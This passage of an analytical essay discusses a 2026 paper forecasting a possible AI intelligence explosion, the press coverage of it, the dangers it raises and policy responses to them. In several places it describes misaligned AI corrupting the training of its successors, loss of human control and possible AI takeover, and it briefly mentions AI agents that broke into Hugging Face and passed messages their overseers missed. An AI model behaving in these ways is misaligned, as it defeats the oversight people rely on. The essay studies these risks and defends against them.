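The paper lists four things that could play the part of the stoves:

- Ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work.
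- Experiments need computing power, and training needs data.
- Some research tasks may be hard to automate.
- Some processes take a long time however many researchers there are.

Chan and colleagues have a numerical estimate only for the first. They think the available data can't settle whether experiments need more computing power as the largest models grow. They expect that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Models can instead practise on problems with checkable answers, but checking is slower and more expensive in fields such as biology. There are no data on which tasks will resist automation, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

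They conclude that an explosion is consistent with the existing evidence. That is a modest conclusion, because a fizzle is consistent with it too.

### A year of progress in five weeks

The paper's most striking number is that AI could eventually make a year's worth of progress, at today's pace, in about five weeks. The calculation uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Write A for the quality of AI software, λ for how much extra researchers help, and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research,

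growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. This is the same as saying that r is above 1, because r is λ divided by β.

Historical data from three areas of AI research give an average of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes four and a half months, roughly the current pace. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, growth is more than ten times as fast, so a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

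The figure therefore describes the pace about a year and a half after full automation, provided that r stays the same and no other bottleneck appears. If r were 1.2, the lowest of the three central estimates, reaching that pace would take more than two and a half years with the same β. In two of the three areas, the uncertainty range also includes values of r below 1, at which progress would slow down.

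Like Eth and Davidson, Chan and colleagues think r would be lower if computing power stopped growing. Some of their other simplifications lead them to underestimate progress. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the first stage of training. The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it doesn't include a sudden jump from adding millions of researchers.

### The headlines

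News reports often gave the conclusion before the conditions. The Chinese article *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, by 董, said in its headline that a year of AI progress might take only five weeks in future, and explained the assumptions further down. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but later added that the researchers consider one far from certain. In Romania, the headline of Jucan's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* (2026) said the "godfathers of AI" were worried that the technology would undergo a dangerous explosion.

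A Korean report, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (2026), by 정, mentioned human extinction in its first paragraph, although the paper mentions it only as the most extreme result of losing control. The report also presented the claim that AI could do most months-long research projects within two years as the researchers' own view, whereas the paper attributes a similar date to "some tentative extrapolations".

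The researchers are partly responsible for the alarm, since they warn that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". They do not predict an explosion, but a reader who saw only the headlines might think they do. If none came, that reader might add the paper to a list of failed prophecies like the one Thelot cites.

### Many problems at once

Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which an explosion could make AI more dangerous. The first is that society might not adapt in time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, but in biology defence could fall behind because vaccines take a long time to produce and distribute.

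The second danger is loss of control. People who no longer do the research lose the chance to notice faults and, eventually, the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also corrupt the training of its successors. Dawn Song, who co-wrote the paper, told the Wall Street Journal that people already need AI to monitor the work of AI agents. The third danger is concentration of power.

The paper also gives reasons why the effects might be milder. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it was superhuman at everything, which would give people more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back new technology even after superintelligence arrived. AI could also speed up safety research.

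William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had published a longer list of dangers in March 2025, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. It includes AI takeover and new weapons, but also a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and arrangements that could fix one set of values for a very long time. It also covers the rights of digital minds, races to claim resources in space, damage to people's ability to work out what is true, and even abundance.

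MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the "all or nothing" view of alignment, which holds that misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity and aligned AI solves all our other problems. They argue that some problems will arise before anyone has a superintelligence to help with them, and that some opportunities to act will close early. For example, good advice on how to share resources in space might come too late if countries had already raced to claim them.

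Rapid progress makes many problems worse at once because the same governments, courts and experts have to deal with all of them, and their attention is limited. If technology advanced by a century in a decade, a law that took four years to pass would arrive after forty years' worth of change. Officials might manage ten new problems spread over a century but fail if all ten arrived within a few years.

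MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect rapid change without an explosion. They think once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, it would produce a century of technological progress in a decade, even if computing power stopped growing and there was no software feedback loop. If they are right, the world could change quickly without the second and third steps of the chain. But Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about how quickly people can test and adopt new technology apply to this forecast too.

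### The sentence that named no mechanism

Hinton and Bengio had also signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023. Its signatories wanted the risk of extinction from AI treated as "a global priority", along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't say how AI might cause extinction. People worried about engineered viruses could therefore sign it alongside people worried about superintelligence, but it gave critics no argument to test and governments no particular activity to regulate.

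In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote the statement and add their own mechanism, arguing that AI won't stop at human level, that superintelligent AI will probably pursue the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. They also quote two of Hinton's estimates: a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and, in April 2024, a risk of more than 50 per cent from "the existential threat". Without a mechanism behind these figures, it is hard to tell whether they conflict or what evidence should change them.

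The 2026 paper is easier to criticise because showing that r is well below 1 would answer its main argument for a software explosion, though not necessarily its concerns about oversight.

### How a small group could escape its checks

The argument about power concentration has four premises:

1. A small group has much more useful AI than everyone else.
2. The AI does what the group wants.
3. It can replace or overpower the people and institutions that would normally restrain the group.
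4. Nobody closes the gap or takes the AI away in time.

The second premise is the opposite of misalignment, so success at alignment could make this danger worse. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers and officials to carry out unlawful orders, and they may refuse. If obedient AI did their jobs, fewer people could refuse. The AI would have to be good at those jobs, but it wouldn't have to be superintelligent.

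Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly "out-think and out-execute" everyone else. A state with a modest lead in military research might use an explosion to make that lead decisive. People with secret access to the best AI might use it to persuade important decision-makers. Even if nobody ever gained such an advantage, fear of it could lead rivals to attack first.

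The kind of explosion also affects who would gain power. According to Davidson and colleagues, one based on software alone would probably begin in the United States and give power to the owners of the chips and algorithms. If better chip technology were also necessary, other countries in the supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, would share that power. An explosion that included chip factories and other industry would spread power more widely, and might give China and the Gulf states a larger share.

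The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Several companies have models of similar ability, open-weight models are only months behind, and a group that seized power would have to stay ahead of all of them. A short lead would matter much more in an explosion, but a government could also keep its lead by law, for instance by banning anyone else from using the best models.

Some safety measures could concentrate power further. Chan and colleagues warn that a government able to slow AI research might do so at every company except one it favours.

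### Smith's doubt about the debate

Smith begins *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* with Vinge's fiction, in which AI becomes godlike almost as soon as it passes a threshold. He complains that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs is about this kind of event. People argue about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to "pace the frontier" to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion.

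Smith doesn't mean that AI is safe. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), published in September, had discussed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Smith's two missing pieces were making sceptics "properly scared" and then doing the same for China.

Events in 2026 support his doubt about the debate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need an explosion, and a better estimate of r wouldn't have helped anyone at OpenAI notice the agents' message board. Slowing the most advanced research wouldn't take back the open-weight models that criminals can already download. Someone who treats the explosion as the main question might also conclude that there is little to worry about if it isn't going to happen.

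### Direction and speed

Two days after Smith's essay, the philosopher Dan Williams made a related argument about sceptics in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He describes a "superintelligence perspective" that amounts to the first four steps of the chain, all expected soon. Each step combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go.

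Williams is sceptical of this view, partly because, like Thorstad, he thinks extraordinary claims need strong evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments are only about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence more uneven, and change more gradual. A sceptic who expects the transformation to take thirty years instead of three still expects it within the lifetimes of people now at school.

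He also thinks sceptics should allow that they may be wrong about speed. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

Sceptics disagree about where AI is heading. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI or whether it is possible. He thinks that if it is possible, it is many innovations away, and larger language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a story futurists have told since the 1960s to avoid the technical details.

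Williams could reply that this isn't one of the strongest sceptical arguments. AI is already doing much of the work of AI research, so Newport can't dismiss the whole idea as a story. But Newport may be right that the missing innovations are the hard part, and the models in Epoch AI's test fell short at inventing a training method. As his title indicates, Newport still thinks pursuing superintelligence can cause harm. A person can therefore reject the singularity claim more completely than Williams's sceptics do and still want companies to change course.

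### How much time remains

The best reply to Smith is that speed determines how much time people have to act. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that differing expectations about speed also explain most of the remaining disagreement about how urgent the danger is. Many of those who are less worried now expect AI to match humans within a few years, but think it will take much longer to transform the physical world.

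Cotra suggests measuring this by progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. If, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, how many years of progress at the old human pace would happen in each calendar year? Two people who agree on when AI will reach this level could still want very different policies if one expects two years of progress per calendar year and the other expects fifty.

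Suppose a dangerous ability is six years away at today's pace of progress, and a safeguard against it takes three years to build. If the pace stays the same, the safeguard will be ready three years early. If the pace doubles, the two will arrive together. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the dangerous ability will arrive after about seven months, and people will be without the safeguard for almost two and a half years.

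In this example, doubling the pace is enough to use up all the spare time. METR estimated that Anthropic had already roughly doubled its pace, so speed can become a practical concern before anyone settles whether r is above 1. Faster AI could also help build the safeguard sooner, at least for software.

This reply is weak for abilities that already exist, because if a model can already help criminals break into hospitals, the safeguard is late whatever happens next. Smith's doubt is therefore more convincing about present dangers than about future ones that need years of preparation. Paul Christiano draws the most urgent conclusion. He thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and, according to Mowshowitz, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

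### Which dangers need which steps

The table compares the three specific dangers with the five steps in the chain of claims. A step is required if the danger can't happen without it, aggravating if it makes the danger more likely or more serious, and irrelevant if it does neither directly.

| Step in the chain | Loss of control | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI automates AI research | Aggravating | Irrelevant | Aggravating |
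| 2. Progress accelerates | Aggravating | Aggravating | Aggravating |
| 3. Superintelligence follows | Aggravating | Aggravating | Aggravating |
| 4. The world changes quickly | Aggravating | Aggravating | Aggravating |
| 5. People cannot foresee or steer the result | Required in part | Aggravating | Irrelevant |

Automated research can make a loss of control more likely even if progress doesn't speed up, because fewer people see the work and a misaligned system may help train its successor. It also helps a company's leaders concentrate power, since they depend less on researchers who might refuse to take part or alert the press. Whether people or machines developed the model makes no direct difference to the risk of misuse.

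Acceleration leaves operators less time to correct faults and defenders less time to prepare. It also turns a short lead over rivals into a long one, which is why it matters so much for power concentration. But none of the three arguments requires acceleration. Operators can fail to act on a warning even when they have weeks to respond, criminals can use models that already exist, and a lead can come from money or law.

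Superintelligence would make deception harder to detect, might give attackers entirely new weapons, and could let a small group outwit every institution that tried to restrain it. The July agents and today's hacking models are well below that level, so serious harm doesn't require superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for near-certain extinction, however, depends on it.

Rapid change outside the laboratories would give faulty systems access to more important machinery and give attackers more targets. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and rapid change could replace them with AI before anyone had made new rules to provide that check. The effect on misuse is the least certain, because the same speed could deliver vaccines and software fixes sooner.

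The last step relates differently to each danger. Loss of control requires only half of it, because by definition people can't steer the systems, but they may have foreseen the problem. Misuse can happen in a well-governed world, but it would be worse if governments couldn't enforce safeguards. The danger in power concentration is that a few people can steer the result, and they would lose their power too if nobody could.

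### Policies with and without an explosion

Chan and colleagues make three groups of requests to governments, and most would be useful even if AI progress levelled off.

The first group of proposals would give governments a better view of what happens inside AI companies. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and any incidents involving their internal systems. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as inspectors from America's nuclear regulator do at power plants. The reports would improve estimates of r and could also reveal ordinary safety failures. For example, an inspector at OpenAI might have asked why isolated agents were leaving one another messages. CSET points out that the early transparency laws don't focus on signs of automated AI research.

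This is also the least controversial group. Almost all of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency, but they were split over "red lines" that companies must not cross. One proposed red line would stop AI from improving itself without human approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts, notes that it is unclear what would count as meaningful approval. A person could click "accept" on a thousand changes a day without reviewing them.

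The second group would let governments steer or slow an explosion, and the case for it depends more on whether one is coming. Some of its measures are useful in any case, such as testing dangerous AI on isolated networks and being able to pause particular research. Others mainly make sense if progress accelerates, such as the speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities in GovAI's summary. A limit set well above the current pace would have little effect on companies unless an explosion began. But to enforce an international agreement on such a limit, countries would need ways to check each other's compliance, and they would have to develop these in advance.

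Whether preparation is worthwhile depends on the chance of an explosion. To take invented figures, if preparation cost $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage in an explosion, it would pay for itself at any chance above 5 per cent. Even Ege Erdil's relatively sceptical estimate of about 20 per cent is well above that threshold. The calculation is less favourable for measures that could themselves do harm. Chan and colleagues want countries to clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. This might prevent a misunderstanding, but a threat could also start a conflict over an explosion that would never have happened.

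The third group would help society adapt. It includes medical defences against engineered diseases, emergency plans, AI that follows the law when governments use it, and tools that help citizens detect and challenge unlawful uses. Better medical defences would also help in a natural pandemic, and legal limits on government AI would be useful even if officials adopted AI slowly.

The research organisation RAND takes a similar approach to uncertainty. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open because nobody knows how the transition to superintelligence will unfold. The strategy includes safety research, ways to verify agreements, crisis plans and better information for decision-makers. But it is also meant to secure an American advantage, which China may see as a reason to develop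 AI faster. This could make those agreements harder to reach.
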